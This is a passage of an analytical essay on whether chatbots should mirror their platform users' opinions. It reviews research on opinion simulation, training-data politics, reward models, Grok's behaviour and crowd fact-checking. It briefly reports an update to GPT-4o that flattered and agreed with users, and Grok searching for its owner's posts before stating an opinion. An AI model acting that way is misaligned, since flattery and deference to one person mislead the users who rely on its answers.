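Newer models can estimate public opinion accurately enough for a chatbot to describe its spread fairly well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), estimates by Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 for groups of Europeans differed from the real answers by a total variation distance of about 0.06, so about six in every hundred answers would have to change for the two sets to agree. A statistical model based on demographics came close, at about 0.068, so this level of accuracy doesn't require much insight into the groups.

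It is harder for a model to answer as a group would than to describe the group's answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models were more accurate when they stated a group's percentages than when they produced sample answers from it. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared a model's stated distribution with the probabilities behind its own answers. Across six models, the two disagreed about the most likely answer on a large fraction of questions. So a model might correctly report that most people want a higher minimum wage but usually recommend job training when speaking for them.

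More capable models do not necessarily close this gap. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer survey questions as 640 invented people. Their answers differed from the real population's by 23 to 31 percentage points, and the recent GPT-6-sol, at 31 points, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. The researchers set the models to always pick their most probable answer, so answers could vary only because the invented people differed.

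But simulated answers often vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The simulated answers had only about 24% of the variance of the real ones. When asked whether dodging fares on public transport is ever justified, real people gave answers with a standard deviation of 1.66. The simulated answers were almost unanimous, with a standard deviation of 0.38 or 0.12, depending on how the researchers sampled them.

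For questions with a short list of answers, the developer can avoid this problem by having the model estimate the group's percentages and then using an ordinary program to draw an answer at random in those proportions. Training on survey data can improve the estimates. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on how American groups had answered more than 3,000 survey questions, then tested them on other questions. Their best model was at a Wasserstein distance of 0.094 from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving every option an equal share yields 0.178, and two samples of real people differ by 0.031, so the model closed a little over half of the gap between those two figures.

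The second half of the premise is therefore partly true. A developer with a good survey of its users can make a system give the majority answer to a multiple-choice question, or roughly match the distribution of users' answers. But this requires surveying the platform's own users, and the defender of mirroring hoped to use their posts instead. The method also supplies only the choice of answer, so the chatbot still has to write a reply in the group's manner and with the group's reasons. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that pretrained models are better suited than post-trained ones to writing as members of a group, and warns that models may reduce groups to caricatures.

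### Exaggeration in imitations of X users

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested such imitation on X. From a public collection of 21 million interactions about the 2024 American presidential election, they selected 1,186 users who had each posted at least 50 times. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families then impersonated these users. Each model received a post that the real user had answered and wrote its own reply for comparison with the original. In one version, the model received only the user's estimated political leaning, and in the other it received the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets. Software classified every reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

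Giving the models users' tweets made the imitations more consistent. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time when it was given only their leaning, and 95% when it was given their tweets. But for users whose posts were neutral on balance, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. In most models, the imitated partisans also followed their party's line more closely than the real ones did.

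The models also exaggerated the style of real tweets. About one real tweet in eight contained an emoji and one in 27 a hashtag, while more than 49% of Mistral's replies used them. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones. About 5% of real replies were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Google's models exceeded that rate once they had seen a user's tweets, and most models tended to write replies that were more toxic than the typical tweet they had been shown.

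The loss of neutral replies is the most serious of these faults for a chatbot meant to speak for the average user. A model that exaggerates both sides equally can get the overall balance between the parties right while rarely sounding like the people in the middle. The models in this study, however, caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

The experiment has limits as a test of mirroring. The instructions asked for replies of at most 100 characters, which leaves room for little more than a slogan, and the sample tweets were all political. The larger Gemini model reproduced users' political positions better than the others, so the problem varies between models. The models also worked from a prompt, and a model trained on millions of posts might behave differently. Nudo and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to rely on slogans and partisan labels because these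 predict the surrounding words well, but the experiment does not test this.

### Agreeing with the person in the chat

A chatbot can also start to mirror the individual user instead of the group. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Comparing a chatbot's answers with a population's average would not reliably reveal this fault, because a chatbot that agrees with each user can still match the average overall.

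Asking a chatbot the same question while varying what it knows about the person asking can show whether it tailors its answers to individuals. A chatbot that mirrored a group would give everyone the same answer, or at least the same odds of each answer. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) ran a test of this kind on ChatGPT shortly after the American midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers recruited 167 users in five states with close Senate races, who put the same election questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Two language models from different companies, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring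 the Republican side).

Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.16 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain (p < .001). It is less clear whether memory pulled answers towards the user's own party. The estimated pull was 0.08 standard deviations, and a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if there were no pull (p = .07). In a similar audit of 160 users before the election, the estimate was 0.10. These effects are small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

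ChatGPT's most partisan behaviour in the audit was not visibly connected to memory. When participants named a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named one candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, 17 with memory on and 17 with it off.

The audit may understate how much a chatbot will adjust its answers to agree with someone. The questions were scripted, so participants did not argue their case or object to answers the way people do in real conversations. ChatGPT also reported a history of political conversations for only half of the participants, and it may have had little information about the politics of the rest.

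## How training data and later stages shape a model's opinions

The fourth premise of the argument for mirroring is that a platform's posts can be used to obtain its users' average view. This is true only if training on posts moves a model's opinions towards those of the people who wrote them, and later stages leave those opinions roughly unchanged.

### Further training on partisan text

A direct way to test whether text changes a model's opinions is to train a finished model further on writing from one political camp and see whether its answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They put together six collections of roughly equal size. Three held left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and three held Reddit posts from left-leaning, non-political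 and right-leaning forums. Before training, they used a program to remove hateful material.

The researchers measured opinions with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so the researchers showed it each statement with a gap for the verb of agreement, then compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short replies, and another program classified whether each reply agreed with the statement.

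Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news articles by 0.64. Most of the shifts were small, and Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's existing leaning is hard to change.

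Since the versions of each model differed only in the extra text, the text must have caused the differences between them. This supports the premise, and a defender of mirroring could add that forum posts affected RoBERTa more than journalism did. But the researchers chose forums for their politics, while a developer who trains on a whole platform includes posts from every side, and their effects partly cancel out. The date of the text also matters, since most versions of RoBERTa ended up further from the centre after training on text from what the researchers call the post-Trump period than on text from the pre-Trump period.

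### The politics of ordinary training text

Most pretraining text isn't political. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much is political and which way that part leans. They studied three models whose developers have published the training text: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six collections, excluding sections devoted to code and mathematics. They then used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

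| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
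| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training collections contained less political content than the pretraining ones, but it was more lopsided.

These ratios do not apply to every question. The left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and the right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A collection could contain twice as many left-leaning documents overall and still be evenly split on immigration.

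The classifier also makes mistakes, which can distort the ratio in either direction. It found 59% of the left-leaning news articles that people had labelled and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from OLMo 3's training text, it found 81% and 89%. If missed documents were the only errors, the true imbalance would be larger than the measured one. Correcting Dolma 3's figures with the rates from its own documents raises its ratio from about 1.8 to 1.9.

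False alarms could have the opposite effect. About 94% of Dolma 3's documents counted as neutral. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1% of those as left-leaning, about a quarter of the documents with that label would be errors. The 145 test documents can't be used to measure how often this happens, because all of them leaned left or right. However, Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, which doesn't require the classifier. The imbalance ran the same way in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, so the direction of the skew is more trustworthy than its size.

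### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models share the opinions in their training text. They chose eight policy issues, including a larger welfare state, stricter immigration policy and more protection for the environment. For each issue, they scored a collection as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents),

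so that 1 means every document with a position supports the policy and −1 means every one opposes it. To score the models on the same issues, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in six wordings, some of them reversed, combined each wording with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement, enough to separate a steady position from a quirk of phrasing.

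Across the eight issues, the stances of a model and its training text had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. Of the seven pairings of a model with a text collection, six had correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. The seventh, Pythia with the Pile, had a correlation of only 0.66, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no relation, probably because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

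The correlation ignores how strong opinions are overall, so a value of 0.88 does not mean that a model holds 88% of its training data's opinions. A model that supported or opposed every policy half as strongly as its training text would have a correlation of 1. So would a model whose stance score was higher than its text's by the same amount on every issue, even if that turned mild opposition into support. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98.

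A more serious difficulty is that the four pretraining collections closely resemble one another. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, so a model's opinions will also match text that it never read. If a model correlates with one collection at a, and that collection correlates with another at b, the model's correlation with the other collection must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

OLMo 3's pretrained version correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92. A second collection that correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.96 must therefore correlate with the model at about 0.77 or higher, whether or not OLMo 3 trained on it. So a high correlation is weak evidence that a particular collection produced a particular model's opinions.

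A model's opinions may also resemble those in its training text because the people who write most web pages may be similar to the people who write example answers and rate chatbots. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compared how models from different regions judge political figures, describes the same problem. A developer's home region affects its choice of training text, the languages its model supports and the moderation rules it applies, and outsiders cannot easily separate these influences. Measurement errors could also make the text and the models look more alike than they are. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the documents' stances, and roughly a quarter of the positions it reported in a validation test were wrong. The resemblance would be exaggerated if it tends to resolve unclear cases in line with its own leaning and other models share that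 leaning.

Ceron and colleagues therefore call their result associative rather than causal. Only an experiment that changes the training text could show whether a model's opinions would change in proportion.

### News that a government scripted

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 2 13B, a model trained on relatively little Chinese, and trained copies of it on different Chinese texts. They trained one copy on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media covering the same topics and dates, and another on random Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same standard post-training in English.

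When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news or random web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that China is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no. Both sets of news covered the same subjects, so the difference between those two copies' answers must come from what was written about those subjects. The opinions also persisted after post-training, even though it was in a different language.

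This is better evidence for the premise than any correlation, because it shows that a modest amount of text can change a model's political answers. It also suggests that a source can have influence when it supplies much of the text on one subject, even if it is a tiny part of all training text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, 1.64% of documents shared long passages with the state-coordinated material. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

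Posts from X probably also influence a model most on subjects that little other text covers. For example, they may be most of what anyone has written about a feud between two of the platform's celebrities. On immigration, a model can also learn from generations of writing by governments, newspapers and academics, so the posts probably have less influence. This is a problem for the proposal to mirror the average user, because a defender wants that user's view mainly on long-running disputes like immigration.

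The Chinese material also shows how text can become separated from its source. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere, and a model trained on them had no sign that a government department wrote the words. An organized campaign on X could hide its source in the same way if ordinary accounts copied its slogans. Giving every account equal weight corrects for heavy posters, but it would make this problem worse if many accounts each repeated the same message once.

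To test whether state media affect commercial models, Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. GPT-3.5 was more favourable to China's institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. They also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The models portrayed the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, also found that current models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than the models in the original study did. These comparisons are again correlational, since countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But they are consistent with the experiment, and they suggest that a chatbot on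 an international platform may give different opinions in different languages even if its developer didn't intend it to.

### Training on posts from X

None of this evidence comes from X. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, did train models on posts from the platform, but they measured abilities, safety and personality instead of political opinions. They selected two sets of posts from a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. One set had posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and the other had posts of more than 100 tokens that had received no response. They trained four small models on one set, the other, or mixtures of the two, then gave them the same brief post-training.

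For one of them, Llama 3 8B, the researchers added two comparisons that are more relevant here. They trained one version on a random sample of posts, which is closer to what a developer would get by collecting everything, and another on the same amount of ordinary web text. The table gives the model's scores out of 100. The first two measures cover school science questions with step-by-step reasoning and finding information in a long text, and higher scores are better. On the last measure, a higher score means the model complied more with harmful requests.

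| Further training | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage. Much of the loss on science questions came from the model choosing an answer without reasoning first. Any further training did some harm, so comparing the last row with the untouched model would exaggerate the effect of the posts. Random posts were no worse than web text for science questions, but they were about 14 points worse for long texts and raised compliance with harmful requests by another 8 points.

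The main experiment mostly compares two kinds of post from X, so its results don't measure the effect of X as a whole. The two kinds differ in both length and popularity. When Xing and colleagues separated these, popularity had the larger effect on science questions, lowering the score by 16.6 points compared with 10.0 for shortness. Shortness had the larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, raising it by 28.6 points compared with 6.4 for popularity. So a developer who gives more weight to posts with many likes, which is one way of defining the average post, affects how the model reasons as well as whose views it picks up.

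The personality results show large changes but are less dependable. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations and scored the answers for various traits. After training on short, popular posts, Llama 3 8B scored 75.7 for psychopathy, up from 2.2 in the original model, and its narcissism score rose from 33.5 to 47.0. But training on long posts without engagement also raised its psychopathy score, to 39.7, while an even mixture of the two sets raised it only to 29.4. Qwen 2.5 7B, another of the four models, scored about 1 or lower for psychopathy whichever set it was trained on. Because the psychopathy score varied so much with the model and the mixture, it is hard to attribute the increases to the character of the posts.

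Later training repaired some of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the affected Llama model on up to 50,000 examples of instructions with good answers, 4.8 times as much text as the posts. The best repaired versions still did worse than the original model, but the gap shrank from about 20 points to 17.3 on science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful compliance. Training on ordinary web text helped less.

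These were small models, and the researchers trained them only on posts after pretraining. A company that mixes posts into a much larger collection from the start would dilute them. Smaller adjustments also do less harm. When Xing and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, to a tenth of its usual value, Llama scored 87.6 on long texts after training on the popular posts, only about 4 points lower than after training on the long ones. But the smaller steps left the model worse at predicting the posts. A defender of mirroring faces a similar trade-off with opinions, because a model keeps its earlier views if the posts have too little weight but picks up more than their authors' views if they have a lot.

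### What the reward model favours

Post-training can change which opinions a model expresses, even if posts in the training data have already influenced them. Ceron and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 suggest that post-training often reinforces the model's existing leanings. The example answers used in post-training took a stronger position than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, in the same direction each time, and the pretrained model already leaned that way. This is only one family of models, though, and its developers were not trying to change its politics.

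The developer's other tool is the reward model, whose scores can outweigh the pretraining text, so it matters whose opinions score well. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages by taking

share of answer i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers.

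Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the same measure of closeness as Santurkar and colleagues.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset, built from people's conversations with chatbots, the best model's match with all participants was 0.930 and the worst model's was 0.732. But the models' rankings of the 60 groups, from best matched to worst, were largely similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and tended to be further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

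This is surprising, because Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthier Americans. The two studies looked at different models, which may be enough to explain the difference. The conversion from scores to percentages may also contribute. When a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the formula produces nearly equal percentages, which best match the groups that are most evenly divided. A good match would then reflect a lack of strong preferences more than sympathy with a group. Elle also didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot, so the study can't show which opinions the resulting chatbot would have expressed.

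A developer might try to make a reward model judge as a platform's users would by telling it which group to represent. Elle tested three ways of doing this, including a short biography and an instruction to answer as a woman. The effects were small, and in most cases the reward models matched a group better without the instruction. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better. The dependable alternative is to recruit raters from the platform's users and train a new reward model on their choices. That could bring the chatbot closer to the users, but it relies on asking a sample of them rather than reading their posts.

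### Instructions from the developer

Changing the system prompt can alter a model's political answers much faster than training can. Waight and colleagues mention a case in which xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses had steered it towards a particular political topic. This did not require any shift in the opinions of X's users.

The New York Times (2025) tried to measure how updates changed Grok's political answers in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. It asked successive versions of the chatbot 41 political questions written by the survey organization NORC. By 11 July 2025, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. In one case, Musk publicly objected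 to an answer that named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and the next version named low fertility instead.

The mixed pattern suggests that a developer's control is imperfect, since Musk had complained about left-wing bias and presumably did not want any answers to move left. It also makes mirroring an unlikely explanation, because users would have had to move right on the economy and left on abortion in time for each new version. But the versions may have differed in training as well as in their instructions, so the test can't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of any other changes xAI made.

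If the developer publishes an instruction of this kind, people can read it, whereas a skew in the training text or the reward model is much harder to inspect. But reading the instruction is not enough to predict its effects, because the model still has to interpret it. For instance, an instruction to be sceptical of the media could affect answers on subjects that its writer never considered.

### Opinions that arrive by search

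Retrieval seems the most promising option for those who favor mirroring, since it lets a chatbot consult users' current posts without any training. The result depends on which posts the chatbot looks for. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The visible record of its steps showed that it searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison found no instruction in the system prompt to do this.

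xAI later gave an explanation. Asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, but it also had the information that xAI had built it, and so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the instructions. In this case the chatbot did take an opinion from a post on X, and the post came from the platform's owner. Access to everyone's posts is no guarantee that a chatbot will sample them fairly.

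A test that Convovo reported in October 2026 suggests that search can have a very large effect on a model's political choices. When asked to choose between candidates with search on, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races. Without search, it was tested on only 30 races, declining to choose in 27 and choosing the Democrat in the other three.

The figures do not show that Grok absorbed the politics of X from its search results. A search can return news reports and campaign pages as well as posts. The testers also used xAI's interface for programmers, with a prompt that required Grok to choose, so the results may not apply to someone who asks an open question on X. The requests also contained hidden tokens that the testers had not written. If those tokens carried instructions from xAI that changed when search was on, the comparison mixed the effect of the search results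 with the effect of a different prompt.

The 92% also can't be compared directly with users' preferences. Suppose 55% of the relevant users preferred the Republican in each race. A chatbot that gave the majority answer would choose the Republican every time, while one that matched the distribution would do so 55% of the time. A chatbot could therefore reach 92% by copying the choice of a slight majority, by exaggerating users' views, or by drawing on a source unrelated to users. To distinguish these explanations, the testers would need a survey of users of X in each race and a record of every page the search returned.

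### How far posts alone can go

The experiments with partisan forums and scripted news leave little doubt that text can cause changes in a model's opinions. But the premise is also that users' posts are enough to give a model the average user's view. Grok's first version is a counterexample, because it had live access to its users' posts and still didn't sound like them.

To test the premise properly, a developer would survey a random sample of users on a few hundred questions, train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes the platform's posts, and give both the same post-training. If the copy trained on the posts matched the survey answers more closely, the posts would have supplied some of the users' views. Switching the system prompt and search on and off would then show how much of that gain remained in the finished product. None of the studies above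 combines these steps.

The evidence so far supports only a modest version of the premise. Users' posts can be one useful source, mainly on subjects about which little else exists, if the developer corrects for who writes them. On an old and divided question such as immigration, the chatbot's answer also depends on the rest of the training text, the reward model, the system prompt and any search results. The developer controls all of these, and also decides which posts to use and how much weight to give them. A developer who trains on users' posts therefore keeps most of the influence that mirroring was supposed to transfer to users, and can now attribute the results to them.

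## When the majority view is a guide to the truth

The last premise of the argument for mirroring is that expressing the average user's view does not sacrifice too much accuracy or safety. This premise looks weak on accuracy, since a chatbot that mirrors its users copies their mistakes. But a defender can reply, with support from a theorem, that a large group makes fewer mistakes than its members do, so the majority answer may be more accurate than any one user's or developer's.

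### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer. Their votes are also independent, so learning that one person got it right doesn't make it any more or less likely that another did. The probability that the majority is right is then

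sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0.

With 101 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters about 99.9% of the time. If each voter has a 45% chance instead, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. The voters need not be equally accurate, as long as their average chance of being right is comfortably above one half.

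The theorem favours only a chatbot that gives the majority answer. A chatbot that gave each answer as often as users do would be right about 55% of the time in the first example, the same as a randomly chosen user. A developer also can't tell from the votes alone whether users are right more or less than half the time. A split of 60 to 40 looks the same whether the 60 are right or wrong, so someone has to check users' answers to a sample of questions against the correct ones.

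### When users copy one another

Independence is the harder condition to meet on a social platform. Suppose each of the 101 users repeats what one of five popular accounts said without looking into the question, and about 20 users follow each account. If each account has an independent 55% chance of being right, the majority of users is right about 59% of the time. Counting posts would suggest 101 independent opinions when there are only five.

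Users who never copy each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. Suppose that on three quarters of questions the evidence in circulation is fair, and each user has a 60% chance of being right. On the other quarter, everyone has seen a misleading video, and the chance drops to 40%. Each user is right 55% of the time overall. If each user had an independent 55% chance on every question, the majority of 101 users would be right about 84% of the time. But with the video, the majority is right on about 98% of the first kind of question and 2% of the second, or about 74% overall. Adding a million users would raise this only to 75%, because they would have seen the video too.

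Something similar happened on X after the American "No Kings" protests of October 2025. X users can write corrections to posts, called Community Notes, which other users rate. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft note about protest footage shown on MSNBC. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, Grok then told users that multiple fact-checks had dated the footage to 2017, but it was referring to the unapproved draft. A user who saw the screenshot, the senator's post and Grok's reply could have counted them as three separate sources when all three traced back to that draft.

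Independent judgement also requires people who check things for themselves, and Grok may have reduced the number who do. Indicator reports on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data from before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period for establishing a trend, and other changes at X could have contributed to the shortfall.

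### Crowds that check facts well

Under better conditions, ordinary people judge news surprisingly well as a group. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out, partly because they seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 randomly chosen articles after reading only the headline and opening. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207, spending up to half an hour on each.

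The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see the article's publisher, the average rating of a group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. For a group of 22, the correlation was 0.66. Many individual participants misjudged the headlines, so the accuracy came from combining their ratings, as one would expect from Condorcet's theorem.

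The groups of 22 amateurs came close to matching a professional but did not do better. Their ratings were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which contains less random error than one fact-checker's rating. A fourth professional whose ratings correlated with each of the three at 0.62 would correlate with their average at about 0.72. The groups' result is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

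However, the experiment removed most of what makes a platform's average unreliable. Participants could not choose which articles to rate, so a campaign could not have sent its supporters to defend one. They answered survey questions about accuracy instead of replying to each other in public. On a platform, people post for many other reasons, and a few people write most of the posts. Allen and colleagues also deliberately balanced the parties, and they warn that where one group far outnumbers another, the majority could "certify untruths" about the minority.

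Community Notes deals with this last problem in its scoring rule. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the system explains each rating as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Community Notes estimates the terms from the ratings and shows a note only if its helpfulness term is high enough. Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1, approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, and the first two terms are zero. If all 80 approve of a note and all 20 reject it, its helpfulness is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. If 60% of each camp approve of another note, its helpfulness is 0.6 and its viewpoint is 0. Community Notes therefore ranks the second note higher, although the first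 has the higher average approval, 80% to 60%.

Under this rule, X often displays nothing. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of these posts, 15.6% had at least one note written by contributors, and 3.3% had a note that X displayed. Political posts attracted notes more often than technology posts, but X displayed a note on about 13% of the political posts that had one, compared with about a third of the technology posts that had one. Disagreement between the camps may explain part of this difference, although the study didn't test that. A false note could also pass if both camps share the same mistake.

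A chatbot can work with such a crowd without copying its opinions. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes, with supporting evidence, on 1,597 posts over three months. Human contributors with different views then rated the notes under the usual rule.

### Popular mistakes

Condorcet's theorem counts against the majority when people are more likely to choose a wrong answer than the right one. A language model can repeat such popular errors, because in pretraining it learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021) with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than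 smaller ones, even though they were better at other tasks. A plausible reason is that larger models predict human text more accurately, including its mistakes.

Those older models mostly came straight from pretraining. Current chatbots have been through post-training and can usually search for evidence, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less truthful today. It is still relevant to mirroring because it shows what can happen when a model gets better only at imitation.

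Current models still struggle with fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had given each claim. This is harder than telling true from false, and two careful people could disagree over neighbouring ratings. The models did better when given selected evidence, which suggests that they had lacked information about the claims. A better estimate of public opinion would not have given them that information.

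### Grok as a fact-checker

Users of X already rely on Grok to check facts. Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% of requests to Grok as attempts to verify something and another 36.6% as requests for information. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, put fact-checking at 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and its rival Perplexity. The estimates differ partly because the studies defined fact-checking differently and covered different periods and languages. Wack and Warren report that the latest version of *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025. Indicator notes that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

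Someone who doubts a post can already read the replies and see how many people liked it, so they would have little reason to ask a chatbot that mirrored the average user whether the post is true. They ask Grok because they want something the replies don't provide. Among the doubted posts in Wack and Warren's data that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. A chatbot that sided with either the doubters or the people who liked the posts would have given every post the same rating.

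Still, not everyone who asks wants to learn the answer. A language model that Wack and Warren used to sort the requests classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some people ask Grok to win an argument. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users made through Grok with 50 they wrote themselves. Within a day, 36 of the direct corrections had drawn a personal attack, and none of those made through Grok had. The sample is small, and the people who used Grok may already have been more polite, but if the result holds, it gives users a reason to call on Grok even when they know the answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found that the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users may be choosing the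 chatbot they expect to agree with them.

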